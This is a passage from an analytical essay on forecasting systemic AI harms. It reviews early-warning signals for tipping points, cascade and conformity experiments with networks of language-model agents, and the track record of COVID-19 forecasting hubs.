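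Voitalov and colleagues also argue that no hypothesis test could settle the matter, because a finite set of degrees can always look like a power law when it isn't one, or the reverse. They have a fair point about statistics, but a claim that can't be tested is a poor basis for forecasts. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) describes two camps, one concerned with ideal networks that grow forever and the other with real, finite ones, and notes that the result about vanishing epidemic thresholds holds only for infinite networks. The exponent is also hard to estimate. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. In 9.9% of them, changing how many of the nodes tied at the cutoff were included moved the estimate across the line between finite and infinite variance.

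Knowing that a network has large hubs is enough for many purposes, but the exact curve matters when someone extrapolates to disasters bigger than any on record. If one event in 10 exceeds size 10 and one in 100 exceeds size 100, a power law and a log-normal curve can both fit. But the power law gives a one in 10,000 chance of an event exceeding size 10,000, while the log-normal gives about one in 200,000. Shalizi raised this objection to doom scenarios on the blog Three-Toed Sloth (2012), using solar flares as the example. He argued that data that barely support a power law also give little support to the catastrophe it predicts.

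### Warning signals before a tipping point

Some researchers hope to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing what causes it. They rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point.

The simplest model has a system that drifts back towards equilibrium at a recovery rate λ while random shocks of strength σ keep knocking it away. The pull towards equilibrium shrinks the variance V at a rate of 2λV, and the shocks add to it at a rate of σ². These balance when

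variance = σ² / (2λ)

The other signal is autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. After a time Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of any displacement remains, so

autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

The variance and autocorrelation both rise as the recovery rate λ falls towards zero. If λ drops from 1 to 0.1 per month, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation of monthly measurements goes from 0.37 to 0.90. But the variance also grows tenfold if λ stays the same and σ², the strength of outside disturbances, grows tenfold, so stronger disturbances can be mistaken for a failing system.

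Researchers often tested these signals by looking for them before historical collapses, and found them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed why this test is flawed. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size, and kept conditions constant so that nothing was pushing it towards a tipping point. Some populations died out anyway, by chance. In the 266 such cases they examined, variance and autocorrelation rose just before the collapse more often than in the simulations as a whole, and many of the collapses showed a strong "warning" of a change in conditions that wasn't happening. To reach the critical size by chance, a population has to drift a long way in one direction, which raises both measures.

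The fallacy in the title comes from a 1968 California case in which a prosecutor argued that an innocent person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching a description, which differs from the chance that a person who matches is innocent. Likewise, the share of collapses that had a warning differs from the share of warnings that precede a collapse. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured false alarms on simulated data. When they set an alarm based on variance to catch 90% of approaching collapses, its false-alarm rate was 49%. If 10 of every 1,000 monitored systems are approaching collapse, that alarm would catch nine of them and go off for about 485 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in 55 would be correct.

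Their remedy is replication, with systems that survive as well as systems that collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five beehives that were infested with parasitic mites and later lost with five that were treated and survived. They scored each signal by its chance of ranking a lost hive above a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5. On daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. On readings taken every 20 minutes, they scored 0.53 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored higher, at 0.57 on the daily data and 0.66 on the 20-minute data. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, but the team's simulations suggest a reason for the failure. The simulated colonies did slow down before collapse, but the signals took about 1,600 days of data to become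 statistically significant, and never did so reliably within a year.

Other systems show warning signals when no collapse is coming, or collapse without showing any. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of system that always show the signals but never tip. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual signals do not appear before a collapse. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that variability rose before every known crash it covers, and also on seven occasions when no crash followed.

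The most prominent dispute is about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, 2023) estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Panahi, Kong and colleagues, 2024) put the collapse between 2040 and 2065. But when van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023), the statistical warning signals depended on which stretch of time they analysed. They proposed instead monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. In the 50,000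 simulated collapses of *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), the standard signals had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Two hundred years is a demanding lead time, but collapsing and surviving runs remained statistically indistinguishable until shortly before the end.

There is also evidence against this view. Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, looked for critical slowing down in 27 climate models' simulations of the historical period. None showed it in a sea-surface temperature index that does show it in real observations. Boers argues that since nothing else in the models produces the signal, the observed one probably reflects a change in the circulation and could mean that the circulation is losing stability. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also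 concludes that the models may overstate the circulation's stability.

*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. Participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken, but also that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false positives. Direct measurements go back only about 20 years. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) points out that there is also no observed collapse against which to test a method. Methods for predicting society-wide AI failure also lack an observed case to test against, and they have far less physics to draw on.

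### Trigger thresholds in AI policy

Kasirzadeh's proposal to monitor AI harms for critical thresholds and early warning signals would need trigger thresholds, which are levels at which a rule requires somebody to act. The ecological record suggests caution about basing these thresholds on rising variance or autocorrelation. Critical slowing down, which produces those signals, occurs when conditions change gradually. The CrowdStrike outage came from a sudden shock, a faulty update sent to every customer at once, so even a perfect detector would have had nothing to detect beforehand. A fixed level may also be the wrong kind of trigger. Research from Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that the Atlantic circulation may have no fixed temperature at which it breaks down, because the speed of warming matters too. The speed of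 AI adoption could matter in the same way if societies adapt to AI at a limited pace.

Weak signals can still justify inexpensive responses. *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences* observes that evidence too weak to convict a suspect could be strong enough to justify quarantining a possible carrier of a deadly disease. Acting makes sense if p × L > C, where p is the chance that the alarm is genuine, L is the loss that action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. If one alarm in 55 is genuine, the loss must be more than 55 times the cost for action to make sense. An extra audit could easily meet that condition, but a national shutdown of a widely used model might not. Regulators would do better to tie expensive measures to something they can count directly, such as the share of hospitals that depend on one supplier.

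### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike planets, people react to predictions about them, and their reactions can make a prediction come true or prevent it from coming true. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw so much money that the bank fails.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still be right if the forecaster knows how people will respond. Suppose a fault would hit 100 hospitals if nobody gave a warning, and one hospital protects itself for every two that the forecast says will be hit. If the forecast is F, the number hit is 100 − F/2. A forecast of 100 would be wrong because only 50 hospitals would then be hit, but a forecast of 67 would be about right.

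This works only if the response changes smoothly. If hospitals ignore any forecast below 50 failures but all switch the tool off at 50 or above, a low forecast leads to 100 failures and a high one leads to none, so no forecast is correct. Real forecasters also have to estimate the response, which may change as people learn how much to trust the forecasts.

People's reactions to warnings also make it hard to judge how accurate past warnings were. If an alarm leads to action and no disaster follows, the alarm may have been false or the action may have worked. Forecasters can reduce this ambiguity by stating in advance what they expect with and without action, or by warning a random half of the organisations at risk. Neither method helps much when the warning is for a whole society, because there is no unwarned group to compare it with.

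### Guidance without a forecast

A model can still be useful if it can't forecast. No model could have picked out which of Watts's thousand shocks would set off a global cascade, and forecasts of individual online cascades have similar limits. But a hospital regulator doesn't need to know when the next fault will happen to see that two independent suppliers are less likely to fail at once than a single supplier is to fail. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* similarly recommends warning signals as "hypothesis-generating tools" that call for further investigation.

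Advice from a model used this way still has to hold when the assumptions change. Extra contacts help a disease to spread but can stop a threshold cascade, so advice to cut links could be right or harmful depending on which process is at work. Someone has to find out which one it is, by experiment if possible, because similarity is easily mistaken for influence. If language models stand in for people in a simulation, someone also has to check whether they behave like those people. The advice should also be better than a simple rule, such as limiting any one supplier's share, and it should depend on something that observation could contradict. For example, the case for two suppliers assumes that their faults are independent. If the regulator found in the records that both suppliers' tools failed on the same days, it would have little reason to pay for the second one.

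## The case for predicting only where the parts can be measured: networks of AI agents

Sceptics doubt that anyone can work out from observation alone how one person affects another. AI agents are easier to study because a researcher can describe a situation to an agent thousands of times, changing only one detail, and record each answer. On the measurement-first view, researchers can therefore predict what a network of agents will do, provided they have measured everything the agents respond to.

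### From one agent to a thousand

Baumann and Starnini tested the idea on networks of 1,000 agents, all running Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few agents, the seeds, began by sharing a political post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the program gave the agent the number of contacts who supported it and asked for a yes or no on sharing it. Agents could change a no to a yes when more contacts shared, but they could not take back a yes. The cascade ended when a round brought no new sharers.

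They predicted the size of these cascades from the answers of single agents, in four steps:

1. Measure f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have shared. Baumann and Starnini put each combination of post, m and k to the model 200 times, for 147 values of k up to 155. That took about two million queries per post.
2. Work out the probability F(m, k) that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have. Each new sharer gives the agent another chance, so it stays out only if it declines every time: F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]. If the chance is 0.2 at the first sharer and 0.3 at the second, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44.
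3. Let q be the probability that a link leads to a sharer. Mean-field theory gives q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ (k pₖ / z) A(k, q). Here ρ₀ is the share of seeds, pₖ is the share of agents with k contacts, and z is the average number of contacts. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of an agent's other k − 1 contacts shares with probability q.
4. Start with q at zero and feed each result back into the equation until it stops changing. The final q gives the size of the cascade. If a slightly larger seed makes that size leap, the network has a tipping point there.

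The table gives the predicted share of seeds at which a cascade reaches half the agents. The sparse network has two contacts per agent on average, the denser one has five, and the network with hubs has about six.

| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Seeds needed, sparse network | Seeds needed, denser network | Seeds needed, network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
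| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.02 | more than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations, which ran a language model at every node, came close to these predictions. On the denser network, the share of seeds needed ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% across the four posts, compared with a predicted 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, it ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, compared with a predicted 4.4% to 13.3%.

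The second column explains much of the difference between posts. If everyone had three contacts, each new sharer could pass the post to two others. The initial reproduction number would then be about 1.64 for the gun post and 0.04 for "Migration must be stopped."

### Why 2 in 10 is not the same as 20 in 100

When 20% of an agent's contacts had shared a post, the agent's probability of sharing it depended on how many contacts it had. An agent with 10 contacts, 2 of which had shared, shared with a probability of at most 0.01. For an agent with 100 contacts, 20 of which had shared, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. This differs from threshold models like Watts's, which usually assume that people respond to the fraction of their contacts who have acted.

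The number of sharers needed to make an agent likely to share depended on how many contacts it had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven of them had. With 152 contacts, it took between about 12 and 18, which is more sharers but a smaller fraction of the contacts.

A researcher who ignores the number of contacts will therefore mispredict the cascade. Baumann and Starnini showed this by averaging the curves for all the values of k in a network and giving every agent the average curve. The average counted each value of k once, however many agents had it. On the network with hubs, 71% of agents had three to five contacts, but the curves for ten or more contacts, which described only 11% of agents, made up 94% of the average's weight. The average curve thus resembled the response of a hub, and it predicted that a seed of 1% or less would be enough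 for any of the posts to take over. Weighting each curve by the number of agents it described reduced the average error in the predicted size, across all the posts and networks, from 14% of the agents to 9%.

The averaged curve can also underestimate sharing. For the gun post on the sparse network, it gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 0.45 chance of sharing, when the measured chance was 0.82. The prediction missed a cascade that reached about 73% of the agents.

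Measuring agents in one large group, as some earlier studies did, usually works even less well. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. Every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5% when they assumed that agents respond to the fraction of their contacts who shared a post, but posts hardly spread at all when they assumed that agents respond to the number who shared it.

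These results limit what a regulator can learn from a map of connections. Baumann and Starnini derived a formula for the error and found that network statistics alone can't correct it, because the error also depends on how the response to each post varies with the number of contacts. Correcting it therefore requires measuring how the agents respond as well as mapping their links.

### Predicting conversations

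Agents that write to each other are harder to measure, because every message is different. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a short formula to the agents' observed changes of opinion. They ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents on four language models. Each agent had a persona and friendly or unfriendly ties to some of the others. The agents discussed either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement over eight rounds.

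The formula comes from the Ising model, a description of magnets in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. If the two possible opinions are +1 and −1, then

probability that agent i's next opinion is +1 = σ(β Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + gᵢ)

where sⱼ is the opinion of agent j, Jᵢⱼ is +1 for a friendly tie and −1 for an unfriendly one, β is the strength of peer pressure, and gᵢ is the agent's own leaning. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has no leaning, β is 1, and three friends favour +1 while one opposes it. The sum is 2, and the agent adopts +1 with probability 0.88. In the version that predicted best, friendly and unfriendly ties have different strengths.

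El and colleagues tested the formula on questions they had not used to fit it. Their score gives equal weight to agents that changed their minds and agents that didn't, so predicting that no agent will change its mind scores 50. The formula scored between 75 and 86 when predicting one round ahead, 7 to 28 points above the best baseline.

Its advantage was much smaller when it had to forecast all eight rounds from the opening opinions. It scored between 61 and 77, and its lead over the best baseline ranged from 13 points to almost nothing. For one model on mathematics problems, it scored 68.4, while a baseline that moved every agent towards the group average without using the network scored 68.3.

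The formula transferred to new kinds of network. El and colleagues fitted it on random networks and tested it on three other families, including square and triangular grids, using GPT-4o-mini agents. Over eight rounds, it beat the best baseline by 3 to 26 points.

Individual groups were still hard to predict. When El and colleagues reran a group with the same personas, question and network, it often ended differently, for instance in a split instead of a majority. The formula was better at predicting the share of groups with each type of outcome, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

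### Beliefs that outlast the pressure

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured when agents adopt a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. They told each agent how many of its 10 peers had accepted the claim. The chance of adoption stayed low until enough peers had accepted it, then rose steeply. A plausible claim needed about 3 endorsements from experts or 9.4 from unreliable sources.

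They then linked 30 agents in networks and let the claim spread. It reached an average of 67% of agents on a clustered network, where an agent's contacts are often linked to each other, and 43% on a nearly random network with the same number of links. Clustering helps this kind of contagion because an agent is more likely to hear the claim from several contacts at once.

Consensus was also harder to remove than to establish. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers until the claim took over, then withdrew them all, but the other agents kept believing it. If deployed agents behave like this, stopping the source of a falsehood won't be enough to correct it. The results held for a second small model and for claims about commuting times.

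The prompt may have produced some of this behaviour, because it told agents that they tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. The program also converted the fraction of an agent's contacts who believed the claim into a number out of ten, so an agent with 4 contacts and one with 40 could receive the same message. This probably matters little where agents have similar numbers of contacts, but Baumann and Starnini show that it can matter a great deal on a network with hubs. However, their own theory assumes that an agent's contacts aren't linked to each other, so it is less accurate on clustered networks.

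### Conventions and committed minorities

Experiments with people have found tipping points too. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, randomly paired members each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

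In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end, compared with at least 72% in the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

Centola and colleagues could explain the result with a model in which people choose a name based on their last 12 or so interactions. The model puts the tipping point at 24.3% in a large population. But they estimated memory length from the same ten groups, so the close fit isn't an out-of-sample test. They also warn that 25% is not universal, since the tipping point depends on memory length and on how attached people are to the existing convention.

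In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 AI agents play a similar game, with ten letters to choose from and a record of their last five interactions. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, yet with three of the four models they agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds. The committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the convention.

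Testing agents one at a time could miss what the group would choose. When the only options were the letters Q and M, agents with no memory picked each about equally often, but groups favoured one of them. Ashery and colleagues traced this to lopsided reactions to failure. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, an agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M with probability 0.85. When it had played Q and then M, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Testing agents without memory would not have revealed this bias.

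Researchers can include memory if the game is simple enough. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that mean-field calculations match simulations of such games once the population is large enough. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the measured responses of four models to every possible memory to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. On the most uneven network, a minority typically needed to make up 3% of the agents to overturn a convention if it occupied the hubs, 16% if it was scattered at random, and 35% if it occupied the least connected nodes.

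In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. Dhayalkar measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's view, and checked the results against groups of 12 interacting agents. Changing the network moved a group's final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents, a committed 10% of agents mostly prevented agreement and did little to persuade the others.

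Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The naming game rewards agents for matching each other, so agents that keep the old convention can lose rewards when they meet a persistent minority. Dhayalkar's agents had no such reward, and they heard from one contact at a time and weren't told how many contacts they had. Still, their measured responses predicted each agent's next view better than the textbook rule, in which agents move halfway towards their peer. The results support measuring agents first, but they suggest that a measurement made for one task may not carry over to another.

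### How much of the success is guaranteed?

The most serious objection to the sharing experiment is that it could hardly have failed. Each agent saw only the post, m and k, and had no memory, so f(m, k) described its behaviour completely. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that agreement was to be expected. The experiment does show that leaving out the number of contacts ruins the prediction and that the mean-field approximation works on these networks, but not that anyone could measure a deployed agent as completely. Even with this complete description, the police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, and on two of the three networks the simulations were closer to the forecast from the averaged curve.

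The experiment also used one small model, one short prompt and four posts. Baumann and Starnini didn't test whether rewording the gun post would change its unusual results. El and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about model size. In a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their formula scored 67 to 70 over eight rounds, similar to its scores for the smaller models.

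Memory is a bigger obstacle. In a game with two words, each interaction has four possible outcomes, since each player can choose either word. A memory of five interactions has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states, which a researcher can measure one by one. With ten words, each interaction has 100 possible outcomes, and the same memory has ten billion possible states. An agent that remembers whole conversations has too many possible states to list, so researchers would have to decide which features of its memory matter and check that they had chosen well.

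Critics have also argued that the naming-game results can't be distinguished from data leakage, since the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the groups had tipping points and developed biases their members did not start with. A forecast for the same game can be right even if the agents' behaviour comes from leakage, but leakage is a greater problem when extending the results to unfamiliar tasks, where the models may have nothing to repeat.

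### What a test on deployed agents would require

Deployed agents may not respond to each other as laboratory agents do. Two studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, give different impressions of how much agents affect each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that, on average, commenting on a post had no measurable effect on the content an agent later wrote. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts were followed by more conflict in the same thread. The studies measured different outcomes, so both findings could be right. Both are observational, however, so a heated topic could explain both the early hostility and the later conflict.

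A convincing test would start with the agents' actual instructions, tools and memories, and measure their responses in situations sampled from the platform's logs. It would also need the distribution of contacts, which is rarely known in full and changes as accounts join and leave. Measuring every possible case would be impractical because the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Going from 155 contacts to 10,000 would raise it from two million per post to about eight billion.

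The researchers would therefore have to extrapolate. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism, because the agents' response to the majority kept the same general shape in groups of 20 to 500. But its strength changed somewhat with group size, so the researchers would need to check some of the larger groups directly.

The researchers would then publish their forecasts before the cascades began, along with baselines such as "no change" and a forecast that assumes agents respond the same way however many of their contacts have shared a post. The forecasts should be probabilities and cover many separate cascades, because identical groups can produce different outcomes and small errors matter most near a tipping point. To establish whether agents influence each other, the platform could show randomly chosen agents different numbers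 for how many of their contacts had shared a post. If the company updated the underlying model partway through, the researchers would have to measure the agents again.

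## Does the record in epidemics support the methods?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams forecast deaths week after week, and anyone could compare their forecasts with the official counts. The forecasts were also scored against a baseline, a test still missing for deployed AI agents.

### The susceptible-infected-recovered model

The standard contagion model divides a population of N people into three groups: S people who are susceptible, I who are infected, and R who have recovered (here R is not the reproduction number). Three equations give the daily change in each group:

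dS/dt = −β S I / N

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

dR/dt = γ I

One infected person would infect β people per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N are, so the I infected people cause βSI/N new infections per day. The newly infected move from the susceptible group to the infected group. A fraction γ of the infected recover each day, so the average infection lasts 1/γ days.

If β is 0.4 per day and γ is 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average and causes two others early in the outbreak, so the reproduction number, β/γ, is 2. The outbreak peaks when half the population is no longer susceptible, because each case then causes only one more.

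A small error in β can produce a large error in the forecast within weeks. Early in an outbreak, infections multiply by e^((β − γ)t) over t days. If the true β is 0.36 and a forecaster uses 0.40, the forecast will be about a third too high after one week and about three times the true number after four.

In these equations, anyone can infect anyone. In a network version, infection passes only along links, so people with many contacts tend to catch the disease early, and the disease can run out of new people to infect within a tight cluster. In an agent-based version, each simulated person has an age, a household and a workplace or school, and each infection occurs by chance. The extra detail can make a model more realistic, but the modeller has to find values for many more quantities.

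### Forecasting deaths and cases

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts in a standard format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models of weekly deaths in 55 US locations over 79 weeks. These included a baseline, which predicted that deaths would stay at last week's level, and an ensemble, which for most of the period took the median of all eligible submissions. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline. The ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline on a score that penalises both missing the outcome and giving a wide range.

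Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error was roughly three to four times the one-week error. But the baseline, which predicts no change, also got worse further ahead, so 19 models beat it at four weeks and only 11 at one week.

The ensemble performed best overall because it was rarely far wrong, even though it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. It was the only model to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Every model did best in some places and weeks, but it was hard to know in advance where and when. Taking the median of the forecasts limits the effect of an extreme one. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that the ensemble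 in Europe beat 91% of the contributed models on deaths and 83% on cases.

Even the US ensemble tended to predict too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. It made these errors even though deaths are relatively easy to forecast, because many of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already ill, and nearly all the models used case counts as an input.

Changes in case numbers come with less warning than changes in deaths. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories. During the growth phases of three waves, ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany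 and Poland*, the ensemble did not beat a no-change baseline for cases three and four weeks ahead, although it clearly improved on the baseline for deaths.

An ensemble doesn't need to be large. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) combined models from a year of forecasts for five European countries into ensembles of different sizes. Most of the improvement came with the first three or four models, and they recommend taking a simple median of about four to six. Choosing the models with the best recent scores didn't consistently improve the results, perhaps because a model's past performance didn't reliably predict how well it would do next.

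Mixing different types of model didn't clearly help either, but diversity may still matter, because the pool contained no near-identical models. The levelling-off would also fit the formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers if the models shared some of their errors. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, for example, four models would count as 1.6 independent ones, and the total could never exceed two, however many were added.

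The hub's results support short-range forecasting, but they are weaker evidence for contagion models in particular. The best performers that Cramer and colleagues identified included both transmission models and models that mostly extrapolated trends. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) compared the two approaches on 324 artificial outbreaks. Transmission models performed better relative to statistical ones in 14-day forecasts than in 7-day ones. However, the outbreaks came from an agent-based simulation of transmission, which may have favoured the transmission models. The individual models also did worse on real COVID-19 data.

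### Projecting months ahead

From December 2020, a second project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, projected what would happen over the following months under stated assumptions. Each round of projections usually had four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hub's assumptions stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unanticipated variant invalidated them. Such variants disrupted 7 of the 14 published rounds.

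In the weeks before that happened, the combined projections for the scenarios closest to what actually occurred had 58% less error than a no-change forecast for deaths and 46% less for cases. But they predicted a rise in only 24% of the periods in which the numbers rose. Howerton and colleagues had to choose the closest scenarios afterwards, which they acknowledge could make the projections look more accurate than they were.

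Correct assumptions didn't guarantee a good projection. Two rounds included a range for the Delta variant's transmissibility that agreed with most later estimates, but their projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. The projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, perhaps because the scenarios drew on early data from South Africa.

The hub also helped officials decide to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages in September 2022. For a decision like that, the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters matters more than the exact number of cases. That difference is also harder to check, because officials can observe what happens only with the recommendation or without it.

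### Sweden in the spring of 2020

Modellers have the least data at the start of an outbreak, when governments most want advice. Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, identified 52 studies that appeared to predict the course of Sweden's pandemic in 2020. After a full reading they kept 23, and 12 of those passed a check of their data, assumptions and methods. Only four forecast acceptably, with average errors of 14% to 23%.

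Two of those four were versions of the same model, from *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* (2020). Both benefited from hindsight, because much of what they predicted had already happened. One version used data up to the peak in demand for intensive care, and the other used data up to the end of May.

One of the least accurate models was also very detailed. In April 2020, university researchers released an agent-based simulation of all 10.09 million residents of Sweden, with households, schools and workplaces modelled on national statistics. The table compares its projection under the government's policy at the time with the outcome reported by Yarmol-Matusiak, Cipriano and Stranges (2021) in *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland*.

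| | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths by early July | 96,000 (range 52,000 to 183,000) | About 5,500 |
| Peak demand for intensive care | More than 40 times pre-pandemic capacity, in May | 558 beds on April 25, or 1.06 times pre-pandemic capacity |

Even the low end of the range was more than nine times the actual number of deaths. Sweden recorded 9,816 COVID-19 deaths in all of 2020, according to *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*. When Gerlee and colleagues scaled the projection to the Stockholm region, its average error for intensive care was 868%.

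The projection was conditional, but people becoming more cautious after its release probably doesn't explain its error. Deaths peaked in mid-April, and they typically follow the first symptoms by about two weeks, so infections had probably stopped growing before the projection came out. The assumed rate of spread is a more likely explanation. The projection used doubling times of three days, from European data, and five days, from the growth in Swedish deaths over about two and a half weeks. Even at the slower rate, half of the susceptible population would have caught the virus within 37 days, and modeling households and schools realistically can't correct for an error like that in the rate of spread.

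The researchers did say that if their results diverged from events, this would expose errors in the data or in the understanding of the disease. Many of the other studies made it hard to tell what would count as an error. Gerlee and colleagues found that reports often failed to distinguish clearly between predictions and scenarios. One report aimed to create scenarios but used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times.

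### Which conditions hold for AI

The successful forecasts predicted events that could be counted, looked a few weeks ahead, and had new data every week. They were also scored publicly, and teams could combine their models. Routine outages of AI services come closest to meeting these conditions, and changes in opinion are furthest from them.

Some events relevant to AI risk are easier to count than others. Researchers used internet scans to count the hospitals that the CrowdStrike update disrupted, and similar scans could count AI outages. Wrong answers are harder to count, because a doctor who accepts one may never learn that it was wrong. A platform can record how often people share a post, but somebody has to judge whether the post is false, and people may share things they don't believe. Surveys can measure opinions, although the answers depend on how the questions are worded.

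**Weekly data.** Suppliers could report outages weekly or even hourly. Platforms have equally frequent data on sharing, but outside researchers need access to it. Frequent surveys are possible but noisy. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would take several months to detect a shift in opinion of one point a month.

COVID-19 forecasters could extrapolate a few weeks ahead because infection, illness and death follow one another over weeks. A faulty update gives forecasters no rising curve to extrapolate, so they can at best estimate how often such failures happen and how large they get. A false story may spread and fade between two weekly reports. Opinions usually change so slowly that a forecast of no change is hard to beat over a month, and the shifts that worry people may take years. By then, new AI models will probably have replaced the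 ones whose influence the forecasters measured, much as new variants made COVID-19 scenarios outdated.

Forecasts about AI could also be scored publicly. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* deposited its evaluation plan before the first forecasts, and AI forecasters could do the same. The difficulty is having enough events to score, because large AI failures may happen only a few times a year. Cramer and colleagues had more than 4,000 combinations of place and week across 55 locations and 79 weeks, although neighbouring ones tend to be alike.

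Combining forecasts can help in any field if the forecasters make different mistakes. Teams that rely on the same language model may make the same ones. In the simulated betting market described earlier, adding more copies of one model contributed almost nothing.

### What a hub for AI harms would have to count

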